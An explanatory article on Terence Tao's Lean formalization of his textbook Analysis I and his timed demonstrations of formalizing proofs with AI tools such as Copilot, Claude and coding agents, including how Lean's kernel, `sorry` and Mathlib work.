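# Terence Tao's Lean companion to Analysis I and his demonstrations of AI-assisted formalization

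## Lean, formal proof and how Tao began using them

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, started learning Lean in October 2023. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. In 2025 Tao translated his undergraduate textbook *Analysis I* into Lean, leaving the exercises for readers to fill in. Around the same time, he began recording himself rewriting ordinary proofs in Lean with AI tools, and he reported how long each attempt took and where the tools failed.

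Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it. The author leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply, and the reader supplies them, mostly correctly. A formal proof includes every step, and each one follows from the axioms or an earlier result by a fixed rule of logic. There are far too many steps for a person to check, so programs called proof assistants check them. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and it is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, as Hales writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Rewriting an ordinary statement or proof in a language such as Lean is called formalization. For decades people did this by hand, which took a great deal of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years.

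### What the computer checks

Here is a very small theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```lean
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line gives the theorem a name and, after the colon, its statement. The word `by` opens the proof. The proof itself is the single command `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which proves an equation whose two sides come out the same. Without that command Lean reports an error, because the proof is incomplete. There is a way to silence the error:

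```lean
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. *The Math Is Haunted*, a post on the blog overreacted, shows what happens in the editor when the goal is 2 = 2. A panel beside the code displays the goal, which disappears once the cursor moves past `sorry`, although it is still unproved. The keyword would also dispose of 2 = 3. Lean attaches a warning to the theorem and checks the rest of the file. Someone formalizing a long argument can therefore write the outline first and fill the gaps in any order, and a teacher can set a gap as an exercise, as Tao did in the companion.

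Lean's kernel, a small program, checks the proofs. People seldom write in the bare logical language that the kernel reads. They write tactics, commands that carry out or search for a proof step (`rfl` is one), and each tactic generates a piece of proof for the kernel to check. Lean's developers point out that a bug in a tactic therefore doesn't put the whole system at risk, because the kernel will reject a faulty proof wherever it came from.

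A blue double check mark beside a theorem means that the kernel has accepted a proof of it, but the mark also appears when the theorem contains no `sorry` itself and relies on another theorem that does. According to Lean's reference manual, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a proof depends on, including `sorryAx` if there is a `sorry` anywhere in the chain. For proofs from untrusted sources, the developers recommend stricter checks, in which separate tools replay the finished proof through the kernel. They include unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category, along with code written to deceive.

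Such a check cannot establish that the formal statement is what its author intended. Suppose someone wants a theorem about every natural number *n* greater than 0 but types *n* < 0 by mistake. No natural number is less than 0, so any conclusion follows and the kernel will accept the proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) warns that a verified proof of a flawed statement is mathematically meaningless and that only human review can catch the flaw.

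Few people who write proofs in Lean start from the axioms, because they can cite results already in Mathlib, a library of formalized mathematics. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib in 2017 as a separate library, using existing parts of Lean's core library. By Hales's figures, it now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that it covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial portion of graduate school. The right lemma is often hard to find in a library of that size, and Lean has tactics that search for it. In a typical example from the announcement of Lean 4.7.0, the goal is to show that if *x* belongs to a list, then *f*(*x*) belongs to the list that results from applying *f* to every entry. The tactic `exact?` finds the lemma that proves this and prints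 the line of code that finishes the proof. The related tactic `apply?` lists results that would advance the proof but might not finish it. Both tactics search the library directly and do not use a language model.

AI can take on more of the work than that, but how much the checker helps depends on the task. A system may translate a result into a formal statement, prove a statement someone has already written, or tidy a proof that already works. The checker helps most with proving, because a person can run the kernel on the output without understanding how the system arrived at it. It offers no such protection when the system writes the statement, for the reason above. Tidying is fairly safe as long as the statement stays fixed, since the kernel can check the shorter proof again, although it can't assess whether the new version is readable or useful to anyone else. Bolan and colleagues note,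 however, that some AI tools inside code editors can alter the theorem statements themselves while working on the proofs.

Current practice mixes the three jobs in different proportions. Taylor calls the work "autoformalization" when a language model writes the Lean code with little human input, and "semi-autoformalization" when a person guides the definitions and statements. Tidying can be a large job. In March 2026, the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions. The system generated about 500,000 lines of Lean, and later pruning, which Lean users call "golfing", cut this to about 200,000.

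### A ten-page paper in a month

On a panel in 2014, Tao predicted that mathematicians would one day write their papers in a language that software could check, and the other panellists found the idea preposterous, as Hartnett recounts in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. In July 2022 he began to organize a workshop on computer assistance in mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a co-organizer and prominent advocate of Lean, persuaded him to learn it. Tao also felt he could hardly keep promoting machine-assisted proof without having done any. On 9 October 2023 he announced on social media that he would learn Lean, "using AI assistance as necessary".

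For practice he took a short paper of his own, which answered a question from the forum MathOverflow. It concerns the elementary symmetric means of *n* real numbers $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The *k*th mean is the average of all products of *k* of the numbers:

$$s_k = \binom{n}{k}^{-1} \sum_{|S| = k} \ \prod_{i \in S} y_i$$

where *S* runs over all the ways to choose *k* of the indices from 1 to *n*.

When none of the numbers is negative, a classical inequality of Maclaurin puts these means in order: $s_1 \ge s_2^{1/2} \ge \dots \ge s_n^{1/n}$. With negative numbers the ordering breaks down. For the pair 1 and −1, $s_1$ is 0 while $s_2$ is −1, so a small early mean does not guarantee small later ones. Tao (2023), in *A Maclaurin Type Inequality*, proved that two consecutive small means do. For all $1 \le k < \ell \le n$,

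$$|s_\ell|^{1/\ell} \le C \max\left( \left(\tfrac{\ell}{k}\right)^{1/2} |s_k|^{1/k},\ \left(\tfrac{\ell}{k+1}\right)^{1/2} |s_{k+1}|^{1/(k+1)} \right)$$

where *C* is an absolute constant. The original argument left *C* unspecified. Formalization forced a value out of it, $160e^7$, or about 175,000, which Tao describes as far from the best possible.

He expected the job to take perhaps a week, but he was slowed down, mostly by details that the paper leaves out. An ordinary proof can use the number 3 without explanation, but in Lean the natural number 3 and the real number 3 have different types, and Tao's code kept failing because he had not specified which he meant. In a post of 17 October, Tao (2023) wrote that the minor "obvious" facts were often the hardest to prove, such as the fact that a polynomial that is zero everywhere has only zero coefficients. He added that experts on the Lean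 chat forum could shorten many of his proofs by a factor of five or more. Four days later he had finished the paper's first new theorem. Tao (2023) reported that its proof takes up less than a page in the paper but 200 lines in Lean. About 50 of those lines prove that $\log(e^t + a)$ is convex, which the paper treats as a routine calculus exercise, and apply a standard inequality to it.

The exercise also revealed a mistake in the paper. One step used the expression $\frac{1}{2} \log \frac{n-1}{n-k-1}$, whose denominator is zero when *n* = 3 and *k* = 2. Tao (2023) wrote on 24 October that he got stuck in the proof where he needed *n* − 3 to be positive but had assumed only that *n* was greater than 2. He could easily fix the error because cruder methods cover the small values of *n*, and a footnote in the revised paper credits Lean with finding it. It was the only error he found apart from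 very small typos.

On 27 October Tao (2023) wrote that each line of proof in the repaired section had taken about an hour to formalize, the best-known figure from this period. His ignorance of the language had slowed him in the first week, but by now the obstacle was the tools. One line of the paper rearranges an inequality full of exponents, which is quick to do by hand or in a computer algebra package. Lean had no tactic for simplifying such expressions, so Tao had to apply the laws of exponents one at a time. He was also stuck for a while on the inequality 2*e* − 2 ≤ 8(*e* − 2), which is easy to check with a calculator but requires a rigorous lower bound on *e* to prove formally. He eventually used *e* ≥ 1 + 1 + 1/2.

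He finished on 6 November. In a closing thread Tao estimated that the work had taken perhaps a hundred hours over a month, about 20 times as long as writing the paper in LaTeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use. This total is a better baseline for later timings than the hour per line, which describes one slow stretch; at that rate a hundred hours would have covered only two or three of the ten pages. But it is one person's estimate after the fact, for one fairly elementary paper, and it includes the time he spent learning the language. Other Lean users also wrote or improved several tactics for him along the way, which sped up the last week or so. The Lean files came to about 110 kilobytes, roughly three times the 37 kilobytes of LaTeX source, and Tao suggested that better tools might reasonably aim to bring the factor of 20 in time down towards that factor of three in length.

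Formalization was already faster than ordinary writing in one respect. If Tao changed a hypothesis near the beginning of a long argument, Lean quickly flagged every later step that no longer worked, so he could repair just those. The same change in a LaTeX document requires dozens of small edits by hand, with a fair chance of new errors.

AI played a modest part in this work. GPT, OpenAI's language model, helped Tao pick up the syntax at the start. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that suggests completions as a programmer types, helped more. In October Tao was already calling its ability to anticipate several lines of routine code "uncanny". By 19 November Tao (2023) had learned to write one line of Lean and then describe a similar line in ordinary mathematical English, as a comment. Copilot would often adapt the first line correctly. After defining a quantity *I*₁ by hand, for instance,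 he could get Copilot to define a companion quantity *I*₂ and then write an estimate for it. Copilot was therefore writing formal statements as well as bits of proof, but only by analogy with a line Tao had just written. He did no comparable work without it, so we can't tell from his notes how much time it saved. He still had to ask people on the chat forum about much of what isn't written down about Lean.

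### From one author to fifty

Tao doubted that he would formalize another paper alone, but he had enjoyed the unplanned help from others and soon had a suitable group project. On 9 November 2023 he, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets that grow little under addition. Suppose *A* is a set of vectors whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, with addition modulo 2, and the set of all sums of two members of *A* is at most *K* times as large as *A*. Then shifted copies of some subspace no larger than *A* cover *A*, and the number of copies needed grows no faster than a fixed power of *K*. On 13 November Tao invited volunteers to help formalize the proof. He broke it into lemmas of about five lines each, which people could claim and prove without understanding the rest, and the main work took about three weeks. Tao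 wrote little of the code himself and took this as a sign that mathematicians could lead such projects without being expert in Lean. Johan Commelin, the director of the Mathlib initiative, was less sure that others could do the same, since a less famous organizer would not have attracted so much help.

The Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in September 2024, set out to produce new results instead of formalizing a known proof. It asked which algebraic laws imply which others in magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into a third and need not obey any rule. A law is an identity such as *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, and one law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. One can prove an implication by deriving the second identity from the first by substitution, or refute it by finding one magma that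 satisfies the first law but not the second. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, so there are 22,028,942 possible implications between different laws. More than fifty contributors settled all of them by 14 April 2025. They formalized about 600,000 of the results in Lean, and programs outside Lean derived the rest from these.

Language models contributed little for a project of this size. Conventional automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by fixed logical methods, produced a great many of the results. Language models helped with the code for the project's web pages and completed lines of Lean, and ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that resolved every implication from one law. Bolan and colleagues found that, on most of the hard cases, the models suggested nothing useful beyond what the participants could already propose. The project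 also produced a human-readable version of a proof about law 1689 that had previously been known only from computer searches. Tao worked on this proof when he began recording himself in 2025.

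## How the companion translates the textbook

*Analysis I* builds up the number systems, from the natural numbers to the reals, and then uses them to prove the main theorems of calculus. Tao announced the Lean companion on 31 May 2025. On 15 July he reported in *Formalization complete* (Tao, 2025) that he had translated the main content of Chapters 2 to 11 and both appendices. IssaRice, who keeps a blog of solutions to the book, listed several earlier attempts to formalize it in jeremyscanvic's Hacker News thread, *A Lean companion to Analysis I*. None had got beyond the first few chapters.

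Tao kept the book's order and numbering. Where the book proves a result, the Lean proof generally follows the same argument, even when Lean allows a shorter one. Where the book leaves a proof to the reader, the Lean file has a `sorry`. Tao explains on the project's front page, *Lean formalization of Analysis I*, that he does not intend to add solutions, but he invites readers to copy the files and fill the gaps themselves. He doesn't own the full copyright to the book, so his comments refer to its text without quoting it, and readers need the book beside them.

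This format ruled out Chapter 1, the introduction. For some of its questions, the reader has to make an informal statement precise, so the answer would be a Lean statement rather than a proof of a given one. For others, the reader has to explain why a plausible argument fails. A reader could show that only by trying to fill a `sorry` and getting stuck, perhaps because a theorem requires a hypothesis that isn't available. Most of the chapter also depends on material from later in the book or from *Analysis II*.

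That still leaves many exercises. Rado Kirov, a software engineer who has worked through several chapters, counted about 2,100 `sorry`s in August 2025, using a script that Anthropic's language model Claude wrote for him. He gave the figure in Abramov's (2025) thread *Repositories/forks with exercise solutions*, along with a count of 340 for *Mathematics in Lean*, a standard tutorial.

Tao had not solved all of these exercises himself. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2025) asked in *Lean companion to "Analysis I"* for volunteers to "playtest" them by checking whether the lemmas he had supplied were enough. Three days later a reader, Li Xuanji, reported a problem in the section on multiplication. His proof that multiplication is commutative used two simpler facts, but these came later in the file, where commutativity was supposed to be already proved. Lean had not reported an error because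 the proof of commutativity was a `sorry`. Tao reordered the lemmas. "Finished" therefore meant that every statement and the proofs given in the book were in place. In October, Louis Cabarion (2025) asked in the thread *Play-testing progress* which parts anyone had completed. Kirov answered that he had done Chapters 2 to 5 and Appendix A, and nobody in the thread reported finishing the rest.

### The natural numbers from scratch

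The book introduces the natural numbers through the Peano axioms. Zero is a natural number, and every number *n* has a successor, which Tao writes as *n*++. Zero is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, and proof by induction is valid. The Lean version, in *Analysis I, Section 2.1*, starts from a definition that in outline looks like this:

```lean
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
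  | succ : Nat → Nat
```

In Lean, this is an inductive type, defined by listing the only ways to make a natural number. The last three axioms then become theorems.

The next section, *Addition*, defines addition by recursion on the first number, with the rules 0 + *m* = *m* and (*n*++) + *m* = (*n* + *m*)++. The fact that *n* + 0 = *n* needs a proof, because neither rule covers a zero on the right. Tao supplies the book's proof by induction. It holds for 0 by the first rule, and if it holds for *n*, then (*n*++) + 0 = (*n* + 0)++ = *n*++. He also supplies the proof that addition is commutative. Associativity is an exercise:

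```lean
theorem Nat.add_assoc (a b c : Nat) :
    (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) := by
  sorry
```

A comment beside most results names the corresponding theorem in Mathlib. The companion then adds a few lines, not in the book, that register these numbers in Lean as obeying the usual laws of addition. After that, the reader can use `abel`, a Mathlib tactic that proves identities by rearranging sums. Tao at first withheld such tactics to make students prove the basic laws by hand.

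At the end of the chapter comes the switch to Mathlib, which has its own natural numbers. *Equivalence of naturals*, the epilogue, defines a conversion *t* from Tao's numbers to Mathlib's: *t*(0) = 0 and *t*(*n*++) = *t*(*n*) + 1. Tao proves that *t* matches the two sets of numbers one to one. The reader's job is to show that it also respects addition, multiplication, order and powers. For addition, the main step of the induction runs as follows:

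$$t((n{+}{+}) + m) = t((n + m){+}{+}) = t(n + m) + 1 = t(n) + t(m) + 1 = t(n{+}{+}) + t(m)$$

The first equality uses Tao's definition of addition, the second uses the definition of *t*, the third uses the induction hypothesis, and the last rearranges a sum of Mathlib numbers. To write this in Lean, the reader has to use lemmas from both systems, which is good practice for Chapter 3 onward, where Mathlib's natural numbers replace Tao's.

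Tao did the same with the real numbers. The book constructs them as formal limits of Cauchy sequences of rationals, which are sequences whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. *Equivalence of reals*, the epilogue to Chapter 5, links Tao's version to Mathlib's through Dedekind cuts, which describe a real number by splitting the rationals into those below it and the rest. After each switch to Mathlib's version, the companion is no longer self-contained. Dan Abramov, another software engineer working through the companion, called Tao's solution "a nice compromise". He had worried that a formalization of the book would become unwieldy if it strayed too far from Mathlib, but would lose the appeal of building everything up if it simply used Mathlib.

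### Departures from the book

Tao made some smaller changes to fit Mathlib's conventions. Sequences start at index 0, because Mathlib has far more lemmas for natural numbers that start there. A reader comparing the companion with the book has to shift the formulas. For example, the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is 1/*n* when indexed from 1 and 1/(*n* + 1) when indexed from 0.

Someone who forgets the shift and writes 1/*n* will not get an error for dividing by zero, since Lean gives 1/0 the value 0. Lean users call this a "junk" value. The formal limit of a sequence that isn't Cauchy also has a junk value. Lean handles functions much better if they have a value for every input. The alternative is to supply a proof that *b* is nonzero every time one writes *a*/*b*, and Tao warns that even very basic manipulations then become delicate. With junk values, the condition is part of the theorems instead.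 For example, one theorem says that *a*/*b* times *b* equals *a* if *b* is nonzero. But junk values also make some meaningless statements true. Lean can prove that 1/0 = 0/0, and a proof that a sequence has formal limit 0 doesn't show that the sequence is Cauchy.

The inductive type was a departure, and Tao admitted that he had "cheated" by using it. It makes definitions by recursion easy, but it hides the fact that the Peano axioms are enough on their own. On 3 June a user named Jz Pan showed how to get recursion from the axioms inside Lean, and Tao added a version to the epilogue that day. The epilogue treats the axioms as requirements that any number system might meet, and the exercise is to prove that all systems meeting them are equivalent. One way is to send each Mathlib number *n* to the result of applying the other system's successor *n* times to its zero. Different numbers go to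 different elements because zero is not a successor and different elements have different successors. Induction shows that every element of the other system is reached. Every system that satisfies the axioms is therefore equivalent to Mathlib's numbers, and so to every other such system. Kirov got stuck on this exercise, as he explained in *Help with solving Tao's Analysis Chapter 2 epilogue problem* (Kirov, 2025), though he found the companion as a whole "the right level of challenge".

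Set theory took more thought. The book has both sets and objects that are not sets, such as numbers, and Tao first represented these by two fixed types in Lean and stated the axioms about them. In his first attempt neither type held any data, which made all objects equal, so he added dummy data. Eric Wieser then worried that the design forced the sets and objects to be equal in number and might hide a contradiction, from which a reader could prove anything. Nobody in the discussion settled whether it did. Lean would have accepted the definitions either way, but Kyle Miller suggested leaving the two types unspecified and making them part of the axioms, and Tao agreed that this was better.

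*Formalization of Tao's Analysis I in Lean 4*, an independent project that began before Tao's, avoids Mathlib altogether. It imports nothing from outside Lean's core, so each file can follow the book throughout, and it includes solutions to the exercises. The style rules, in *Formalization of "Analysis I" by Terence Tao*, allow 13 basic tactics and ban the ones that search for proofs, which makes every step visible but the work slow. The project also doesn't teach Mathlib, which is half the purpose of Tao's version. It was still in progress in April 2026. Its author, who acknowledges help from three AI assistants, describes it as a personal learning exercise and Tao's companion as far more advanced.

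### How Tao wrote it

Tao worked from the top down. For a complicated proof, he first wrote the main intermediate claims in Lean, each with a `sorry` for its proof, and then proved that together they gave the result. He repeated this on each claim until only routine pieces remained. Suppose *a* is within 1 of *b*, and *b* is within 1 of *c*. A proof that *a* is within 2 of *c* might start like this:

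```lean
example (a b c : ℝ) (h1 : |a - b| ≤ 1) (h2 : |b - c| ≤ 1) :
    |a - c| ≤ 2 := by
  have key : |a - c| ≤ |a - b| + |b - c| := by
    sorry
  linarith
```

The line beginning with `have` states an intermediate claim, here the triangle inequality. The tactic `linarith` searches the available facts for a combination that proves the goal. Lean accepts the last line, so the claim is enough to prove the goal, and the remaining `sorry` can be filled by finding the right lemma in Mathlib. Checking the outline before proving the claims can save a lot of work on a long proof, because Lean will reject the outline if the claims don't imply the goal. This check can't detect that a claim is false, though.

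Tao liked to finish proofs the way this one ends, by collecting all the relevant facts and letting a tactic combine them. He found such proofs easier to reuse, and sometimes one block of tactics handled several cases.

Most of the translation went smoothly. The tedious parts were computing explicit limits and simplifying expressions with exponents, where Tao still had to look up lemmas one at a time. Exponents had also held him up in 2023. Loogle, a search engine that finds Mathlib results by the shape of a formula, helped a great deal. Installing Lean was harder than some of the mathematics. On the first day Tao spent hours on an error that nobody else could reproduce, and over a week later he traced it to his new antivirus software.

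Tao made little use of AI, even where it would have been faster, because he wanted to improve his own Lean. GitHub Copilot mostly filled in organizational files, such as lists of chapters, and produced near-copies of lemmas he had already written. After he had proved a lemma about sums of series, for instance, it could quickly supply the one for differences. It also wrote some formal statements. When half a dozen were similar, Tao did the first few and Copilot often got the last three or four more or less right. He had used it in much the same way in 2023, and again there is no way to tell how much time it saved. By July he felt that working by hand would teach him little more, and he expected AI tools to make such projects noticeably faster within a year or so. He had no plans to translate *Analysis II*, which another group has since formalized.

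### What readers did with the exercises

Abramov had tried the book's exercises on paper some years earlier and given up, because he was used to finding out quickly whether something worked. Lean let him check his proofs quickly. He compared the experience to "Minecraft for rigorous thought", a remark that Halfspace's *The same colored grass* (2025) quotes with approval. In August 2025 he was solving most of the exercises by hand, with some help from Claude when he got stuck, and looking for the simplest proofs.

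For Kirov, who works outside academia, the checker replaces a teacher he doesn't have. In *Learning Lean*, a blog post from the same month, he describes a meetup where his partner had the right idea for a proof but, in Kirov's view, had not proved it. When the partner replied, "It is a proof to me," Kirov couldn't explain what was missing, but checking the argument in Lean would have settled the disagreement.

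Much of what Lean checks has little to do with analysis, however. Li Xuanji wrote in Abramov's thread that the Lean in the companion was much harder than the mathematics, and Kirov agreed, though he had come to learn Lean. Kirov also found that some of the tactics he needed were missing from the usual tutorials. The next day Tao added a place in the early chapters for readers to leave tips. Kirov still attributed only about a fifth of the difficulty to Lean and Mathlib themselves. His longest proof counted the permutations of a set, and most of it kept track of indices. He thought a careful proof on paper should have included those steps too.

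At that point he asked Claude nearly all his questions. It sometimes invented theorem names, but it usually had a good idea of what ought to exist, so Kirov would state the missing fact and let `exact?` search for it. He thought AI was "very far" from producing correct proofs without human nudging. Six months later he had changed his mind. He had slowed down at Chapter 6 and forgotten most of Mathlib's names, so he set up two copies of Claude Code, an agent that edits files, runs Lean and corrects its own errors. Kirov reports in *Leaning on AI* that the agents completed Sections 6.2 to 6.4 in one weekend in February 2026. He spent at most two hours at the computer and estimated that the work would have taken him ten times as long without AI. The agents also noticed some oddly worded statements, which Kirov checked against the book and found to be typos. He concluded that Claude Code could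 do every exercise in the companion, but he had tried it on only part of one chapter.

He then wondered whether he was defeating the purpose of the exercises. A Hacker News user, vessenes, had raised a related worry when the companion came out. They had learned mathematics through long hours of slow thinking on paper, and suspected that a proof assistant would encourage students to try things at random until something worked. Another user, mseri, pointed to classroom research at Eindhoven University of Technology on Waterproof, software that checks proofs written in a restricted form of ordinary language. By mseri's account, the students benefited from the checking, but they learned a pattern of proof only if the software made them spell it out, and they learned less as it automated more.

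That is a second-hand summary of work on different software, but it fits what Kirov noticed. He didn't mind losing practice at remembering theorem names, which he regards as a search problem, but he thought that reading Claude's solution afterwards gave him only a fraction of the value of working out the idea of a proof himself. He now reads the chapter and sketches each exercise before Claude finishes the proof, and he looks up any tactic or argument he doesn't recognize. This seems a sensible division, since Lean checks a proof quickly without giving away the answer, whereas an agent can supply the answer before the reader has thought about the problem. It is unknown whether this works as well as doing everything by hand, because the companion's readers have described their own progress but nobody has tested how much analysis they learned.

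Kirov thinks the hardest skill in formalization is breaking a theorem into pieces that one can prove separately. He found that doing the exercises by hand would not have taught him this, because the companion already supplies the lemmas. Tao practiced this skill when he wrote the outline, leaving readers mostly to fill in the `sorry`s.

Tao has since gone back to teaching logic at a more basic level. In November 2026, *Lean Grimoire* (Tao, 2026) presented a game in which players combine rules of logic to get from given hypotheses to a conclusion. Tao made the original version, QED, in 2018 and later rebuilt it with a coding agent. Players still have to find the proof themselves, but they can now watch it take shape in Lean as they make their moves, or switch to a fantasy mode in which mathematical statements become potions.

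## What Tao's recorded demonstrations show

In May 2025 the draft paper of the Equational Theories Project stated that all known proofs of one implication were computer-assisted. Bruno Le Floch replied in the forum thread *Alternative proofs of E1689⊢E2* (2025) with a proof that a person can follow, though he took the idea for some of its lemmas from an automated prover. Tao thought it might make "a cute test of modern tooling" and recorded himself trying it the same day.

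### One proof, line by line

The proof starts from law 1689, which states that for all *x*, *y* and *z* in a magma

$$x = (y \diamond x) \diamond ((x \diamond z) \diamond z)$$

and it ends with what Bolan and colleagues call the singleton law, *x* = *y*. In other words, no magma with two different elements can satisfy law 1689. Most of the proof works towards a simpler identity, (*z* ◇ *y*) ◇ *a* = *y* for all *a*, *y* and *z*, and the rest is quick. The identity gives (*d* ◇ *a*) ◇ *c* = *a*, so *a* ◇ *b* is the same as ((*d* ◇ *a*) ◇ *c*) ◇ *b*. By the identity again, this equals *c*. But *c* could have been anything, so all the elements are equal.

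One step from the first lemma shows how Tao worked. Le Floch writes $S_z(x)$ for (*x* ◇ *z*) ◇ *z*. At this point in the argument he sets *z* equal to $S_c(b)$ and notes that

$$S_b(a) \diamond z = ((a \diamond b) \diamond b) \diamond ((b \diamond c) \diamond c) = b$$

The first equality writes out the abbreviations. The second is law 1689 with *b* in place of *x*, *a* ◇ *b* in place of *y*, and *c* in place of *z*. Tao kept Le Floch's sentence in the file as a comment and, with GitHub Copilot's help, wrote a Lean version with a gap for the proof:

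```lean
set z := S c b
have h3 : S b a ◇ z = b := by
  sorry
```

He then tried to fill the gap with `exact?` or with `canonical`, a tactic released that year that searches for a term proving the current goal. In the finished file this line replaces the `sorry`, with a technical argument where the dots stand:

```lean
exact Eq.rec … (Eq.refl b) (h b (a ◇ b) c)
```

The last part, `h b (a ◇ b) c`, is law 1689 with the three substitutions above. The rest starts from *b* = *b* and replaces the *b* on the left with the long expression. A person would more likely have written `(h b (a ◇ b) c).symm`, where `.symm` swaps the two sides of an equation. When the search failed, Tao simplified the goal himself, usually with the tactic `convert`, which accepts a fact that nearly matches the goal and leaves the differences to be proved.

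Tao finished in 48 minutes, but the video had his voice without the code on the screen. He recorded the work again, this time in 33 minutes, and posted a usable video less than three hours after announcing the first result. In *Tools for semi-automated line-by-line formalization*, Tao (2025) put the second run at roughly a minute and a half per line, for an informal proof of 20 to 30 lines. He had just solved every difficulty in the same proof, so the first run's 48 minutes, or about two minutes per line, is the better guide to how long a new proof of this kind might take him.

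Tao told Le Floch that the tools succeeded about half the time, both at translating a sentence into Lean and at proving it. When they failed, he "had to stare at the proof", sometimes to fix a typo he had introduced earlier, and reduce the step to something simpler, which the tools could usually do. Working this way was faster, but he was justifying one line after another with no idea of the overall argument.

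The resulting proof is also hard to read. By Le Floch's second lemma, for every *a* there are *b*, *c* and *d* with a certain property, and $S_c(b)$ works as *d* for any *c*. Tao's file uses *a* for *c* and `(((a ◇ a) ◇ a) ◇ a) ◇ a` for *d*. This is a correct special case, but a reader couldn't tell from it where the choice came from. Tao advised against putting the proof into the project's repository. He left it untidy because he thought the raw version was more instructive.

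Le Floch's own version was the one that went in. He had little experience of Lean and took 220 minutes, by his calculation four and a half times as long as Tao. The ratio is weak evidence of how much Copilot or `canonical` helped, because Tao had been using Lean for a year and a half by then and the two men formalized different arguments. Le Floch first simplified his proof on paper until several steps disappeared, and his Lean proof was somewhat shorter than Tao's. Measuring the tools' effect would require formalizing the same proof with and without them, which neither man did.

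The project already had a formal proof of the implication, translated from an automated prover's output, which Le Floch described as having "zero insight". According to Tao, Vampire, one of the conventional provers the project used, could prove the implication in 0.003 seconds. Jeremy Avigad and Josh Clune then tried Duper, a prover that runs inside Lean and builds proofs for its kernel to check. It proved the theorem without any of Le Floch's lemmas, though Avigad called the proofs "inscrutable". The 33 minutes were therefore unnecessary for establishing that the implication is true. Tao was timing the translation of a particular human argument, where the order of the steps matters as well as the conclusion.

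The proof was also well suited to the method. It was detailed enough for Tao to translate almost mechanically, and it used nothing from Mathlib except tactics, so he never had to search for a lemma. This makes it a poor comparison with the hour per line he reported in 2023. Tao called the implication "a good toy problem" for comparing methods because it is not trivial, but most automated tools can make progress on it. For a harder test, he chose another of the project's implications, from law 650 to law 448.

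### Asking a model for the whole proof

Tao had used Copilot only to complete text at the cursor, and on 12 May he asked the Lean forum what else he might try. The user GasStationManager suggested giving a language model the informal proof and asking it to write the whole proof in Lean, with a `sorry` for each subgoal if necessary. GasStationManager had written a program, LeanTool, that passes Lean's error messages back to the model so it can correct its code.

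By the next morning Tao had posted a second video, in which he asked Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o4-mini to formalize the whole of Le Floch's simplified proof. He gave them the first informal proof and his Lean version as an example to follow. With Claude this took about 20 minutes, including the time Tao spent repairing the code by hand or with `canonical`. o4-mini formalized a couple of steps more or less correctly, then stopped. The demonstration shows that a model could adapt a recent formal proof to a new argument for the same result. The 13-minute difference from the earlier method is not a reliable measure of time saved, because the models had a worked example of almost the same theorem, which Tao said had helped, and he had by then been through the subject twice. One attempt each is also too little to rank the models.

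Le Floch watched the video and listed what had gone wrong. In the last part of the proof, Tao had to swap the sides of about five equations, which Le Floch thought a program could do. The other problems came from powers such as $t^3$ and $t^5$, which the simplified proof uses and for which Claude had defined a general power $y^n$. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the definition also needed a value for $y^0$. In ordinary arithmetic that value is 1, but a magma need not have an element that behaves like 1, and Claude had left the case out. Tao got round this by shifting the exponents, so that the code's second power was really the third. Then the symbol `^` clashed with its existing use in Lean. Since the proof needs only the cube and the fifth power, he eventually defined a separate function for each, as Le Floch had done.

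Tao came across a lemma that equated the square of *t* with *t* times its fourth power, and he blamed Claude for misstating it. Le Floch found that Claude had written the correct statement, $t^3 = t \diamond t^5$. Tao had lowered both exponents by one to fit his shifted definition, and later replaced the new exponents with the words "square" and "fourth", forgetting that they stood for the cube and the fifth power. The mistake could have wasted his time, but it could not have let a false theorem through, because the final statement had not changed. Reports narrated during the work, as this one was, can misattribute errors. Without Le Floch's check, Tao's account would have blamed Claude for Tao's own mistake.

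On 14 May he posted a third version, again of Le Floch's first proof, in the proof assistant Acorn. The user writes successive statements, without tactics, and the software tries to derive each one from those before it. Shreyas Srinivas, another member of the forum, was "not super excited" about Acorn. Tao gave no timing that would allow a comparison.

### Coding agents in 2026

By March 2026 Tao was using Claude Code, the agent Kirov had used for the companion's exercises. It works much as GasStationManager had proposed. Tao posted a recording of himself formalizing a proof with it, and said at the start that two earlier recordings had failed. 7777777phil, a commenter in helloplanets's Hacker News thread *Terence Tao* (2026), summarized them. In the first attempt Tao asked the agent to do the whole job at once. It ran for 45 minutes, used up his token budget, which limits how much text the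 model may process, and crashed the machine without producing a proof. He then divided the job into steps and finished in 25 minutes, but had not shared his screen properly. Before the third attempt, which he published, he wrote out the steps as a recipe.

The comment does not identify the proof, so the 25 minutes can't be compared with the timings from 2025. The contrast between 45 minutes and 25 is also weaker than it looks, because the crash ended the first attempt before it was clear whether the agent would have succeeded with more time, and Tao knew more about where the difficulties were when he tried again. Regardless of the timings, dividing the job let Tao fix a step in one lemma by hand while the agent outlined the next, and his edits did not disturb the agent.

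Tao had to make some of these repairs because, to his surprise, the agent handled the overall structure well but struggled with the lowest-level steps. In 2025 the smallest steps had been the easiest to hand over, though a search tactic was doing many of them at the time. He also advised people to keep practising such steps themselves, because those who rely too much on the tools may be helpless when something goes wrong.

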